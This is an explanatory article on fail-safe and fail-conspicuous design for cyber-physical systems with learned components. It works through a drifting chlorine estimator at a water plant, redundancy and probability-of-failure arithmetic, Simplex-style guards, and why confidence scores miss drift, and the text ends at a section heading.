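# Fail-safe and fail-conspicuous design in AI-enabled cyber-physical systems: which failures operators should see

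## What it means for a system to fail safe or to fail conspicuously

In a cyber-physical system, software reads sensors and acts on the physical world. Examples include cars, aircraft, lifts and waterworks, many of which now contain learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules. Parts of these systems fail, and engineers prepare for that in two ways. Fail-safe design means that a failure leaves the system in a state that does little or no harm, while fail-conspicuous design makes the failure obvious to the people who must act on it. A system can have both properties, one or neither.

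The idea of fail-safe design is more than a century old and has formal definitions. "Fail-conspicuous" is not an established engineering term, but the same goal has older names. Engineers say that a system should "fail obviously" or "fail loudly", computer scientists distinguish "signaled" from "unsignaled" failures, and aircraft designers speak of failure indications.

### The vocabulary of failure

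In 2004, Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues set out the standard definitions in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*. A failure is an event in which what a system delivers departs from what it should deliver. An error is the part of the system's state that may cause a failure, and a fault is the known or presumed cause of an error. Faults can lie dormant for a long time, and many errors never cause a failure. When a part fails, its failure becomes a fault in the larger system. For example, a flaw in the steel of a lift's hoist cable is a fault. If the cable snaps, the cable has failed and the lift has a fault. Whether anyone gets hurt then depends on the safeguards the designers built into the lift.

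If a lift's hoist cables give way, a brake wedges into the guide rails and holds the car. *Basic Design for Safety Principles*, a set of MIT lecture notes by Leveson (2006), lists this brake beside the railway semaphore, whose arm goes to "stop" if its cable breaks, and the air brake, which air pressure holds off, so that a burst line applies it. IEEE's *Fail-safe Systems* traces the fail-safe principle to railway signalling in the late nineteenth century. In each device, the permissive condition (car moving, signal clear, brake off) needs tension, pressure or current to sustain it, and the failure removes that support. No part of the machine has to detect anything. Leveson calls such safeguards passive. Active safeguards are less reliable because they have to detect a hazard before they can correct it.

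A fail-safe design also needs a safe state, meaning a condition the system can enter and hold without causing harm. AIChE (2011), the American professional body for chemical engineers, says designers should first ask what that state is. In its example of a fairground ride, the pods should come down to the ground, where passengers are easier to get out and less likely to be injured. A nuclear reactor can shut down and a spacecraft on a long cruise can go into a sleep mode, but an airliner over the ocean has nowhere to stop safely.

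When stopping would not make a system safe, engineers build it to be fail-operational, meaning that it keeps performing its function after a failure, usually because it contains spare channels. The usual example is autoland, which lands an airliner automatically when the crew can barely see the runway. DINACIA, Uruguay's civil aviation authority, defines a fail-operational system as one that can complete the landing or the roll-out even if any single component fails after the aircraft has passed a set point, such as a given height. The crew can also see how much redundancy they have. In the sample flight manual accompanying the FAA's *Airworthiness Approval of Airborne Systems used for Takeoff, Precision Approach, Landing*, the cockpit shows LAND 3 when autoland is fail-operational and LAND 2 when it is only fail-passive. With LAND 2, the manual provides for the crew to break off the approach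 if the autopilot fails.

Aviation uses "fail-safe" in a broader sense. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, wrote in a 1988 circular that designers should assume any single element can fail on any one flight, however improbable the failure, and should also consider combinations of failures. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which replaced that circular, keeps the fail-safe design concept. Leveson's list of its ingredients for aircraft includes failure indications along with redundancy and isolation, because a pilot may need to fly the plane differently after something breaks. An aircraft designer who says "fail-safe" may therefore already mean that failures should be partly conspicuous, which a railway engineer using the term does not necessarily mean.

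The term that causes the most confusion is fail-silent, which describes a component that gives either correct output or none. Dantas and Nigam (2021), in *Automating Safety and Security Co-Design through Semantically-Rich Architecture Patterns*, rank it as the least demanding requirement for vehicle functions. A fail-silent function must shut off when it fails, so that its wrong results cannot spread. A fail-safe function must also switch to a safe state, and a fail-operational one must keep working at the same level of safety. Their example of a car's headlamps shows why shutting off may not be enough. Fail-silent headlamps would go out, and losing them unexpectedly on a night drive is a level C hazard on a scale that rises from A to D. An unwanted switch to low beam is only level A.

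Avizienis and colleagues use "silent failure" for a system that delivers nothing at all. Most recent writing on AI uses the term for nearly the opposite: wrong behaviour that continues with no sign of it to the operator or the rest of the system. The newer sense is the one that matters for drift, and it corresponds to an unsignaled failure in the older vocabulary. Avizienis and colleagues point out that the detecting mechanism can also go wrong, either by failing to signal a real failure or by raising a false alarm.

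### What the machine does and what people learn

Fail-safe design determines what a machine does after a failure, while fail-conspicuous design determines what the people in charge find out about it. A system can have both properties, only one of them, or neither.

| | Visible to the operator | Hidden from the operator |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | A train's brake line bursts and the train stops itself | A backup sensor replaces a dead one and no message appears |
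| **Unsafe** | An autopilot cuts out, warning sounding, during a climb on one engine | A warehouse robot drives at normal speed on an out-of-date map |

Stopping makes the train fail both safely and conspicuously, since nobody on board can miss that it has stopped. People who think mainly of such machines may come to assume that the two properties always occur together.

A system can fail safe without failing conspicuously, as when a backup sensor takes over from a dead one. The plant runs exactly as before and is safe for now, but the spare is in use and nobody has a reason to order a repair. Engineers call the dead sensor a latent failure, one that stays hidden until a test, a demand or a second failure reveals it. An aircraft that loses one autoland channel may also fly as smoothly as before, but the LAND 2 message keeps the loss from staying hidden. Leveson's general rule is that a protection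 system should report its actions and status to operators or bystanders, and that an interlock that halts a machine should identify itself.

The autopilot case shows that a warning helps only if the person who gets it has the time, skill and controls to act. The FAA cautions in its sample manual that if the autopilot disconnects while the crew are climbing away from an abandoned landing with an engine out, the loss of automatic rudder control can cause large swings in yaw and roll. The pilots know at once that the autopilot has disconnected, but they still have to control an aircraft that is yawing and rolling near the ground.

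That leaves the robot, which is unsafe and looks fine.

### Bainbridge and Norman

The classic argument for making failures obvious comes from process plants. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) observed that automation leaves people to watch the automatic system and step in when it goes wrong, a job she thought close to impossible. Vigilance studies had found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Operators therefore need an alarm to alert them to problems, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Asking operators to keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

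Automatic control makes the job harder still. A controller cancels deviations, so if a pipe begins to leak, it opens a valve a little further and the reading stays the same. Bainbridge wrote that control can "camouflage" a failure in this way until the trend is beyond control. Engineers also call this masking. She recommended that automatic equipment monitor the variables it controls for unusual movement, and that "automatic systems should fail obviously" rather than degrade gracefully, which means getting worse bit by bit. Textbook comparisons of the day listed graceful degradation as an advantage of humans over machines, but Bainbridge did not want it in computers because a slow decline is hard to monitor.

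But Bainbridge advised shutting a process down automatically when that is simple and cheap. For processes that someone has to stabilize instead, such as an aircraft in flight, she thought the right response depends on the time available. If the process can run for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening, a manual response is enough. If a failure unfolds within seconds, the response must be automatic and reliable, whatever it costs. If no such response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought the plant should not be built. She also warned that too many flashing red lights confuse operators. Her position is therefore closer to failing safe where that is cheap and failing obviously everywhere. She based it on vigilance research and reasoning about plants, and offered no experiment comparing obvious failures with graceful ones.

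*The "Problem" of Automation* (Norman, 1989), which the Royal Society published in 1990, examines the same problem in aircraft but identifies a different cause. Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist, argued that people were blaming automation for problems caused by a lack of feedback. His clearest case is a fuel leak on a three-engine airliner cruising at 35,000 feet. As one wing grew lighter, the autopilot held the plane level without alerting the crew. The second officer noticed that the level in tank 3 was dropping even though he was feeding all the engines from tank 2, and he told the captain. The captain sent him back to look at the wing, then saw that the control wheel was turned to the right. By then the plane was about 2,000 pounds out of balance.

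The information had been in the cockpit all along. That kind of autopilot turns the pilots' own control wheel, so anyone could have seen it slowly turning. Norman took part in an informal rerun of the incident in a NASA simulator, and the second officer missed the wheel again, even though he had read the incident report. One informal session does not prove much, but it is a useful warning against counting a failure as conspicuous just because a dial shows it.

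Norman then proposed a thought experiment in which a captain hands control either to the autopilot or to the first officer, who flies by hand. To the captain, both are a kind of automation. But a first officer who had to make larger and larger corrections would eventually mention it and wonder aloud what was going on, whereas the autopilot makes the same corrections without reporting them. To show that the harm comes from the lack of communication rather than from automation, Norman also cited a crash in which automation played no part. The captain had collapsed at the controls, and the first officer suspected nothing because that captain rarely answered anyway.

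According to Norman, designers leave the feedback out because the equipment works without it. A designer who has to build something that holds a plane level has finished when the plane stays level. Norman granted that any competent programmer could add a message for growing rudder correction, or for fuel leaving the wrong tank, but nobody in 1989 knew how to provide such feedback in general, for the next anomaly in some other system. He wanted continual feedback that does not intrude, rather than more alarms, and described single-threshold buzzers, one for each instrument, as an example of how not to inform people. Such feedback is hard to build, and designers also have a reason to keep automation quiet, since every message takes attention from something else.

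Bainbridge and Norman agree that automation can hide a fault by compensating for it, but their remedies differ in a way that matters for slow faults. Bainbridge wants the system to fail obviously, which requires a moment at which it fails. The first officer in Norman's example speaks up earlier, while everything still works and only the effort needed to keep it working has changed.

### Silent failure and silent drift

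In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) argue that organizations rarely adopt an AI system at scale if it looks broken, and that one competent enough to earn routine trust may be more dangerous. The paper is a perspective piece and does not estimate how common failures in such trusted systems are.

For machines that move, Or (2026), in *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, offers a formal definition. Barak Or is the founder and chief executive of STATE16, a company in this market, which is worth bearing in mind when his review concludes that none of the existing research streams supplies a complete safeguard. In his set-up a learned model proposes a physical action, and a separate gate decides whether to authorize it, modify it, block it, fall back to something else or refer it to a person. Two yes-or-no quantities describe the situation. M is 1 if the gate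 would authorize the action given the true physical state of the world, and 0 if not. V is 1 if the evidence available at the time is good enough to commit to a physical action, and 0 if not. A silent physical-action failure, F = 1, occurs when

decision = authorize, and (M = 0 or V = 0).

Or's example is a robot moving down a warehouse aisle at 1.2 metres per second. It takes 0.25 seconds to react, brakes at 1.6 metres per second squared, and keeps a margin of 0.2 metres. The distance it needs to stop is

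1.2 × 0.25 + 1.2² / (2 × 1.6) + 0.2 = 0.30 + 0.45 + 0.20 = 0.95 metres.

Suppose a pallet blocks part of the robot's view, so the robot can rely on only 0.8 metres of clear floor. The gate should reject the move. If it uses a stale map and authorizes the move, the software keeps running, confidence stays high, and the robot rolls forward.

The definition is useful because it places the failure in the decision rather than the crash. It is stricter than ordinary usage, since a harmless action still counts as a silent failure if the evidence for it was too thin (M = 1, V = 0). Nobody can compute M while the robot is running, because that would require knowing the true state of the world, so M is for use in tests and investigations. The formula also leaves out the operator, so F would still be 1 if a red light flashed in the control room while the gate authorized a bad move. "Silent" here means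 that the machine carries on. For fail-conspicuous design, the definition of silent failure needs the further condition that no person gets a usable sign.

Silent drift is a silent failure that grows gradually, as when a sensor ages, a model goes stale or the surroundings change. Or's list of causes of silent failure includes gradual sensor degradation, blocked views and conditions unlike the training data. When a wire breaks, by contrast, the reading jumps, and a simple check on the size of the jump can catch it. Bainbridge remarked that catastrophic breaks are relatively easy to identify. Under drift, the error after t days is roughly r × t, where r is a small daily rate. Each reading is then almost the same as the one before, so people don't see the drift when they compare the current reading with the one from a moment ago, which is the comparison they make most naturally.

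### A water works with a drifting estimator

In a hypothetical example, a water treatment plant disinfects its supply with chlorine, and its operators want the water leaving the plant to contain 1.0 milligram per litre (mg/L). A learned estimator infers the chlorine level from other measurements. A controller adjusts the dose to hold this estimate at 1.0 mg/L, and the control room displays the same estimate.

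Now the estimator begins to drift, overstating the level by another 0.02 mg/L each day. That is less than 0.001 mg/L per hour, too little for anyone to notice on a screen. Whenever the estimate rises above 1.0, the controller reduces the dose to bring it back, so the display stays at 1.0 while the true level falls. Nothing in the plant has stopped, and every component except the estimator is working correctly.

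A fail-safe design would move the plant to a safe state, but it isn't obvious which state is safe. Turning off the dosing pump leaves people drinking water without disinfectant. Shutting off the water stops the bad supply but leaves homes, hospitals and fire hydrants dry, and when pressure drops in the mains, dirty groundwater can seep in through cracks. A short closure may be tolerable if the storage tanks are full. Otherwise, the better candidates are intermediate states. Leveson's list of fallback states includes manual control and a hold, in which the system gives up its normal function but takes steps to limit the damage. At the waterworks, manual control might mean a person with a test kit setting the dose by hand, and a hold might mean a fixed, deliberately high dose. Too much chlorine is also harmful, so the fixed dose has a limit.

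Each of these fallbacks works only after someone or something detects the drift. The lift brake is triggered by the loss of tension when a cable snaps, but a drifting estimator causes no similar loss that could trigger a fallback. Leveson advises that systems that cannot fall passively into a safe state must have hazard detectors of ultra-high reliability, and she adds that it is difficult to make monitors independent of what they monitor. At this water works, an alarm set to sound when the displayed chlorine level drops below 0.8 would stay silent as long as the controller could hold the display at 1.0.

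## How each design responds to silent drift

Adding numbers to the water works example shows how large an error builds up while the display stays steady, and the earliest day each safeguard could catch it.

### The drift day by day

Call the true chlorine level C, the estimate E and the number of days since the drift began t. The drift adds 0.02 mg/L a day, so

E = C + 0.02t.

The controller changes the dose until E equals 1.0, which leaves

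C = 1.0 − 0.02t.

E is 1.0 every day, so raising the low alarm limit from 0.8 to 0.95 would make no difference. Any trip that reads the drifting signal would also miss the drift, because the controller holds that signal on the safe side of the limit.

The error does show up in the dose. Suppose impurities use up 1.0 mg/L of chlorine before the water leaves the plant. Before the drift begins, the pump must add 2.0 mg/L to leave 1.0 mg/L in the water. As the drift grows, the dose falls by the same amount as the true chlorine level.

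| Day | Displayed level (mg/L) | True level (mg/L) | Dose (mg/L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| 25 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 50 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| 60 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

By day 50 the impurities consume all the chlorine that the pump adds. The estimate keeps climbing after that, and once the controller has cut the dose to zero it can no longer compensate, so the displayed level starts to rise. A high alarm set at 1.2 would sound on day 60 and warn the operators of too much chlorine, even though there had been none left for ten days.

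An operator who sees only the level has no sign of the drift for seven weeks. One who also sees the dose could notice that by day 25 it has fallen by a quarter, much as the pilots in Norman's airliner example could have noticed the turned control wheel.

### Trips, spare channels and fallback controllers

The simplest fail-safe mechanism is a limit trip. An analyser measures chlorine in the outgoing water directly, and a separate circuit compares the reading with a limit. If the reading is too low, the circuit overrides the controller and sets the pump to a fixed high dose. With the limit at 0.5 mg/L, the trip acts when 1.0 − 0.02t = 0.5, on day 25. The trip works because the analyser's reading does not pass through the estimator. If the analyser also drifted upwards by 0.02 mg/L a day, it would read 1.0 throughout and the trip would fail, as the alarm does.

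By day 25 people have been drinking under-treated water for weeks. Raising the limit to 0.8 would bring the trip forward to day 10, but ordinary dips in the level would then trigger it more often. Hauge, Lundteigen and colleagues (2009) class an unneeded trip as a "safe" failure in *Reliability Prediction Method for Safety Instrumented Systems*, a handbook for the Norwegian petroleum industry, but warn that it still has drawbacks, including lost production, emissions from flaring and the hazards of restarting the plant. A low limit also catches drift in only one direction. If the estimator drifted downwards, the controller would overdose the water and the true level would reach 1.5 on day 25, which only a high limit could catch.

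Comparing redundant channels can catch drift much sooner. Suppose the plant runs two estimators and flags any gap between them that reaches 0.1. If one is sound and the other drifts, the gap is 0.02t and triggers the flag on day 5. The comparison doesn't show which estimator is wrong, so the automatic response has to be acceptable either way, as the fixed dose is. With a third estimator, the controller can use the middle reading. A single drifting estimator soon gives the highest reading, so the controller ignores it and the water stays at the right level.

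All of this depends on the estimators drifting independently. If two of the three overstate the level by the same growing amount, the middle reading is a drifting one and the comparison flags the sound estimator as faulty. A slight difference between the drifts hardly helps. Suppose a plant has two estimators, one drifting upward by 0.020 mg/L a day and the other by 0.018, and the controller uses the faster-drifting one. The gap between them grows by 0.002 mg/L a day and reaches 0.1 mg/L only on day 50, when there is no chlorine left in the water.

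The most elaborate of these arrangements is the Simplex architecture, which researchers proposed in 1994 as a way to try out new controllers on safety-critical equipment. *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2026) describes its parts: a high-performance controller with no safety guarantee, a simple fallback controller that engineers understand well, and a monitor that switches to the fallback when the system gets into trouble.

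At the water works, the learned estimator and its controller would normally set the dose, with a fixed dose as the fallback. The monitor would need its own chlorine reading, and it would have to switch early enough for the fixed dose to restore the level before much under-chlorinated water left the plant. If it switched back as soon as the level recovered, the same faulty estimator would be setting the dose, and the level would start to fall again.

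### What operators could see

A fail-conspicuous design shows the drift to someone who can deal with it while the plant keeps running. The easiest sign to monitor is the dose, because the controller already has the figure. The dose is down 5% on day 5 and 10% on day 10. To interpret that drop, operators have to know what the dose should be, and the demand for chlorine changes with the temperature and quality of the incoming water. If the dose normally varies by 10%, the drift stays within the usual range until day 10. Cleaner water would also lower the dose, so the trend is a good reason to take a sample but does not prove that the estimator is wrong.

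Some learned components can hide even this clue. In *Operability and Functionality within Advanced Cyber Systems*, Valiaveedu (2026) describes self-learning models that recalibrate to compensate for drift in sensors and equipment, and argues that engineers should compare each round of adjustment with the model's original behaviour. The running total of those adjustments measures effort, as the dose does. If nobody records it, recalibration can mask a failing sensor just as the controller masks a failing estimator.

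Laboratory samples give firmer evidence. A technician measures the outgoing water each day and compares the result with the display. The sample reads C and the display reads 1.0, so the gap is 0.02t and reaches the threshold of 0.1 on day 5. With weekly samples, the gap is first seen to exceed the threshold on day 7, when it is 0.14. The method needs a reference independent of the estimator and a person or program to make the comparison. A technician can write 0.9 in a log beside a displayed 1.0 without thinking about the difference, which was Bainbridge's worry about logs. Statistical drift detectors automate the comparison and allow for noise in the readings.

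A plant with an independent analyser for its trip can also display the margin, which is how far the reading is above the trip limit. The margin starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.25 after twelve and a half days. Operators can work out from the slope that the trip will act in about another twelve and a half days.

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) discusses a similar idea for learned systems, called safety performance indicators. In its example, a self-driving car must not hit pedestrians and, as a lesser goal, should stay at least a metre away from them. If one car often comes closer than that, its sensors may be dirty or faulty. Frequent breaches across the fleet suggest a flaw in the design or in the safety argument behind it. Mechanics and engineers can use this information, but a passenger can do very little with it.

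A plant that has lost its redundancy still works correctly, so the software has to report the loss explicitly. When one of three estimators drifts away from the others, the software has already computed the disagreement and only needs to display it, as the LAND 2 message does in a cockpit. At a water works, the message should probably go to the maintenance crew, since the operators at the desk don't need to do anything differently that day.

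The two approaches work well together here. A message on day 5 gives staff twenty days to recalibrate the estimator before the trip would act. If nobody reads the message, the trip still acts on day 25.

### The arithmetic of latent failures

The trip's analyser has so far worked when needed. But a low-limit trip does nothing during normal operation, so an analyser stuck at 0.9 could go unnoticed for months. Reliability engineers measure the danger from such latent failures by the average probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that a protective device has already failed when it is needed.

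Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Chapter 8. Calculation of PFD using RBD*, a set of lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, derive the standard formula. Suppose dangerous failures that nobody detects occur at a constant rate λ per hour, and that a test every τ hours finds any failure and restores the device to good-as-new condition. At t hours after a test, the probability that the device has failed is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when λt is small. Averaging over the interval gives

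average probability of failure on demand ≈ λτ/2.

The formula includes a factor of one half because a failure at a random moment stays hidden, on average, for half the test interval. With λ = 0.00001 per hour, or one failure in about eleven years, and a yearly test (τ = 8,760 hours), the average probability is 0.044. The trip would therefore fail on one demand in 23, which is equivalent to the plant running without protection for an average of 16 days a year, and nobody would know which days. The probability rises over the year, from almost zero just after a test to more than 0.08 just before the next.

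Now suppose that automatic self-tests reveal 90% of the dangerous failures and a crew repairs each of those in 8 hours. Engineers call the 90% the diagnostic coverage. Only a tenth of the failures stay hidden until the yearly test, and Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Chapter 8. PFD formulas in IEC 61508*, show how to add the repair time for the rest:

0.000001 × 8,760/2 + 0.000009 × 8 = 0.00438 + 0.00007 ≈ 0.0045.

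The risk has fallen by a factor of ten, although the same hardware fails just as often. Revealed failures make up 90% of all failures but account for less than 2% of the lost protection. This arithmetic is a simple argument for making failures conspicuous.

The gain depends on someone repairing the fault promptly. If repairs take a month (730 hours) instead of 8 hours, the result rises to 0.011, and if everyone ignores the fault message until the yearly test, it returns to 0.044. The handbook by Hauge and colleagues therefore tells analysts to check whether a detected fault starts an automatic shutdown or only raises an alarm that an operator must answer. If the plant stops safely during the repair, no protection is lost, because a stopped plant doesn't need it.

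The usual alternative to revealing failures is a second channel. If either of two channels can trip the plant, protection is lost only when both have failed. The probability that both have failed by time t is about (λt)², and its average over the interval is (λτ)²/3, or 0.0026 with the same figures. This is lower than 0.0045, but it holds only if the two channels fail independently.

To allow for common-cause failures, in which one cause disables several channels, engineers assume that a fraction β of each channel's failures also takes out the other. The formula for two channels becomes

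((1 − β)λτ)²/3 + βλτ/2.

The β term behaves like a single channel, however many spares the plant has, and it soon dominates. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, estimated β from about 12,000 maintenance notifications at six oil and gas installations. They suggested 15% for process transmitters, which measure level, pressure, temperature and flow, compared with 6% in a 2013 industry handbook. For fire dampers, they suggested 20% instead of the handbook's 5%. These are rough averages because the number of common-cause events varied widely between installations, but the estimates for every equipment group in the study were higher than the handbook's. They concluded that earlier predictions for redundant systems may have been too optimistic.

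| Arrangement (λ = 0.00001 per hour, yearly test) | Average probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|
| One channel, all failures hidden | 0.044 |
| One channel, 90% of failures revealed and repaired in 8 hours | 0.0045 |
| Two channels, all failures hidden, β = 0 | 0.0026 |
| Two channels, all failures hidden, β = 6% | 0.0049 |
| Two channels, all failures hidden, β = 15% | 0.0084 |
| Two channels, all failures hidden, β = 100% | 0.044 |
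| Two channels, 90% revealed and repaired in 8 hours, β = 15% | 0.0007 |

Once β passes about 5%, two channels with hidden failures do worse than one channel that reveals 90% of its failures. A plant that can afford both a second channel and this level of failure detection should use both.

### Which assumptions fail for learned components

The formulas assume a constant failure rate, independent channels (apart from β) and a periodic test that finds every fault. Drift violates the first assumption even in ordinary sensors, because it starts small after each calibration and grows, whereas a constant rate makes failure as likely the day after a test as on any other day. An estimator that begins to gain 0.02 mg/L a day right after its yearly calibration is off by at least 0.1 mg/L from day 5. It is then wrong for about 360 days of the year, so the chance of finding it wrong on a random day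 is 0.99, not 0.044. To keep the error below 0.1 mg/L, the plant would have to calibrate it at least every five days, however rarely the hardware breaks.

Learned components can also fail together after a single event. When a town switches to a new water source, every estimator trained on the old source can go wrong on the same day, and so can every copy that receives a bad software update. An hourly failure rate describes such events poorly.

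Shared training data weakens the assumption of independence more than any other. Two estimators trained on records of dry years may both overstate the chlorine level in a wet year, even if they run on separate computers with separate sensors. In the formula, β for that kind of failure is close to 100%, so the second channel adds almost no protection. Identical software has a similar problem. *GURU* (2026), a paper on AI for mission-critical engineering, reports that software faults common to every identical copy are the dominant common-cause concern in operating experience with digital controls in nuclear plants, and that the established defence is to use different designs.

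Combining different designs helps, but nobody can say by how much. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that groups of diverse perception systems tend to be more reliable than their members. However, they reject multiplying the failure rates, which would imply that two systems that each fail once in 10,000 demands fail together only once in 100 million. Some situations are hard for any system to interpret, so different systems may fail on them together, and Bloomfield and Rushby see no feasible way to validate that failures are independent. Leveson reached a similar conclusion about conventional software, where separately written versions turned out to share many faults. Valiaveedu goes further and proposes treating AI as a dependent failure mode from the start.

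The periodic test can also miss drift, depending on where its reference answers come from. Hauge and colleagues' handbook uses the term "test independent failures" for faults that a test cannot reveal. For example, technicians may check a gas detector by feeding gas through a special port, but this cannot detect a blockage in the main ports. Rerunning a learned component's original test data has the same weakness. If the component's surroundings have changed but the component has not, it will still pass with the same score as when it entered service. Laboratory analysis of a current water sample avoids this problem because the result does not depend on the training data. A car's perception system has no such convenient reference on the road.

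Designers also cannot assume 90% diagnostic coverage for a learned component. The handbook lists a drifted analogue signal among the faults that self-tests typically detect, but it also reports that manufacturers often claim failure rates ten or more times lower than plants experience, partly because they overestimate coverage. For a learned model, the obvious self-test is its own uncertainty estimate. *GURU* notes that these estimates get worse when the data shift away from the training data, which is when an independent check matters most.

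### Guards for learned controllers

These weaknesses explain why many engineers put a guard around a learned component instead of relying on copies of it. Bloomfield and Rushby separate guards that need no AI from guards that depend on it. A drone that must stay inside permitted airspace can have the first kind, since a conventional navigation system can locate it and a conventional guidance system can turn it back. A self-driving car is harder to guard. Well-tested software may check every planned manoeuvre, but if it relies on the learned perception system's model of the road, it can't account for a pedestrian that the perception system missed. Bloomfield and Rushby write that "it does no good to run safety checks against a faulty model", and the chlorine alarm has the same defect.

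One proposal is to add a conventionally engineered backup with its own simple sensing, such as automatic emergency braking, and accept that its interventions will be crude. To keep them rare, the proposal borrows an idea from nuclear power, where a limitation system steps in before the plant reaches the point of emergency shutdown. In a car, a second learned system could do this. It would only have to be good enough to reduce the number of emergency stops, not trustworthy enough to guarantee safety.

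Jha, Rushby and Shankar (2020) had earlier proposed a perception system that checks itself by prediction. As *A Safety Assurable Human-Inspired Perception Architecture* (2022) summarizes it, one process builds a model of the world and predicts the next observations, and a second, slower process revises the model when the prediction error, or "surprise", becomes high. If a tracked car suddenly vanishes, for example, the slower process might infer that an undetected lorry is blocking the view. Jha, Rushby and Shankar acknowledge that the design is weak against systematic misperceptions that cause no surprise. Slow drift is likely to be one of these, because an error that grows by less than 0.001 mg/L an hour barely disturbs an hourly prediction, and a model that keeps updating on the drifting readings will continue to predict them well.

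Nesti and colleagues built and tested two guarded systems. Both run on a single chip that software divides into isolated halves. One half runs the neural network on ordinary Linux, and the other holds the monitor, the fallback controller and the connections to the motors. Three of the seven authors declare a financial stake in the company that makes that software.

Their first machine is a rotary inverted pendulum, a rod that a motor has to keep upright. A small neural network trained in simulation controls the motor. Every 2 milliseconds the monitor combines the angles and speeds into one index, where 0 means perfect balance and 1 marks the edge of the region from which the fallback controller can certainly recover. The fallback takes over when the index reaches 1, and the network regains control once the index drops below 0.1. The monitor also checks that the network's commands arrive on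 time. When the team gave the rod a strong push, the network's response drove it towards instability, and the monitor switched to the fallback, which steadied the rod. Over 10,000 samples, the slowest round trip through the network took 3.98 of the 4 milliseconds available.

The other machine is a wheeled rover that a neural network steers along a corridor about 20 metres long. Its guard uses distances from a lidar, a laser range sensor, to define three zones around obstacles. It caps the rover's speed at 1.5 metres per second in the outermost zone and 1 metre per second in the middle one, and stops the rover in the innermost. The team drove the rover at a wall at close to its top speed of about 3 metres per second, and the rover stopped before hitting the wall. When they threw a cardboard box in front of it, the guard triggered a stop within one 100-millisecond lidar cycle. They also simulated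 an attack that doubled the network's speed commands. The guard slowed the rover in the bends and wherever it strayed too close to the walls, and the rover still reached the end of the corridor.

These tests on two small laboratory machines show that a guard can contain sudden trouble in a learned controller. None of the tests involved drift, and the guard would probably miss drift in the lidar. The protected half of the chip converts the lidar data into distances and sends the same distances to the guard and the neural network, so a lidar that gradually began to overestimate distances would mislead both. Nesti and colleagues did not study sensor faults, and they recommend adding a separate fault detector for the sensors.

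After the rover stops in the innermost zone, a person has to acknowledge the stop before the network can drive again. The speed caps are a milder intervention and need no acknowledgement. In the simulated attack, the rover finished its course without stopping, so no one had to notice that the network was outputting twice its normal speed. The pendulum sends its status to a web page for monitoring and logging, but it returns control to the network automatically. That suits a push, which is brief. If the network were slowly getting worse, the switches would become more frequent while the rod stayed upright, and an operator would have to check the log to find out.

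Newer proposals make the handover more gradual. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda, would restrict a learned controller's authority step by step as operating conditions approach the limits of what earlier testing and analysis can justify. This avoids abrupt switches, but it is the graceful degradation that Bainbridge distrusted, because each small restriction is easy to miss. If the system recorded every restriction and the gap between what the controller requested and what the guard allowed, maintainers could follow the trend before the fallback takes over completely.

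## How soon drift in a learned component can be detected

At the water works, neither the fail-safe nor the fail-conspicuous design can respond until a comparison shows that the estimator is wrong. How long that takes depends on how noisy the comparison is, how many false alarms the staff will tolerate, and whether the correct value is known.

Learned components need to be checked for drift more than most parts do. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains that a safety case, the evidence that a system's safeguards will work, relies on the system running in environments similar to those its designers considered. Somebody therefore has to notice when the environment is no longer similar.

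### Why confidence is weak evidence

Many learned components attach a confidence score to each answer, but the score may not fall when drift occurs, so it is an unreliable alarm. A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. Engineers check calibration on test data that resemble the training data, and ordinary training does not ensure that it holds on other data.

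Suppose a classifier chooses between two classes from a single reading x, with confidence 1/(1 + e^(−2x)) in the first class, and every reading in its training data lay between −1 and 1. At x = 1 its confidence is 88%. If a faulty sensor then sends x = 5, its confidence rises to 99.995%, although it was never trained on a reading like that. Confidence increases with distance from the boundary between the classes, and an unfamiliar input can be very far from that boundary. Most image classifiers compute confidence in a similar way in their last layer.

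Once the inputs have changed, a high score is a poor reason to trust an answer, though a low score is still a reason to doubt it. This is why Or insists that a model's likelihood is not a safety certificate.

### Changed inputs, changed outputs and worse performance

Statisticians classify shifts by what has changed. In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer for any given input stays the same, as when a hot summer brings warmer water than the training records contain. In a label shift, the mix of right answers changes, as when a bad batch of steel raises the share of faulty parts on a production line from 1% to 10%. In concept drift, the right answer for a given input changes, as can happen when a sensor drifts and the same reading corresponds to a different chlorine level.

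A detector can look for changes in the inputs or outputs, or for worse performance. Input monitoring is easy to set up, but it flags harmless changes. Output monitoring is easier still, since a model usually produces far fewer numbers than it takes in, but it fails at the water works because the controller holds the estimate at 1.0 throughout the drift. Performance is what people care about, but measuring it requires the right answers, called labels.

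*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that labels commonly arrive late or incomplete, and that engineers fall back on measures of input drift even though these correlate only weakly with lost performance. Hospitals have the same problem. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement by five radiology societies, says that nobody can determine a tool's sensitivity or specificity in real time, and suggests comparing its output with the radiologist's final report instead.

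Without labels, no method can detect concept drift that changes the right answers but leaves the input distribution exactly the same. The model produces the same outputs as before, so a detector that has only inputs and outputs receives the same data whether or not the model has gone wrong.

### The cumulative-sum test

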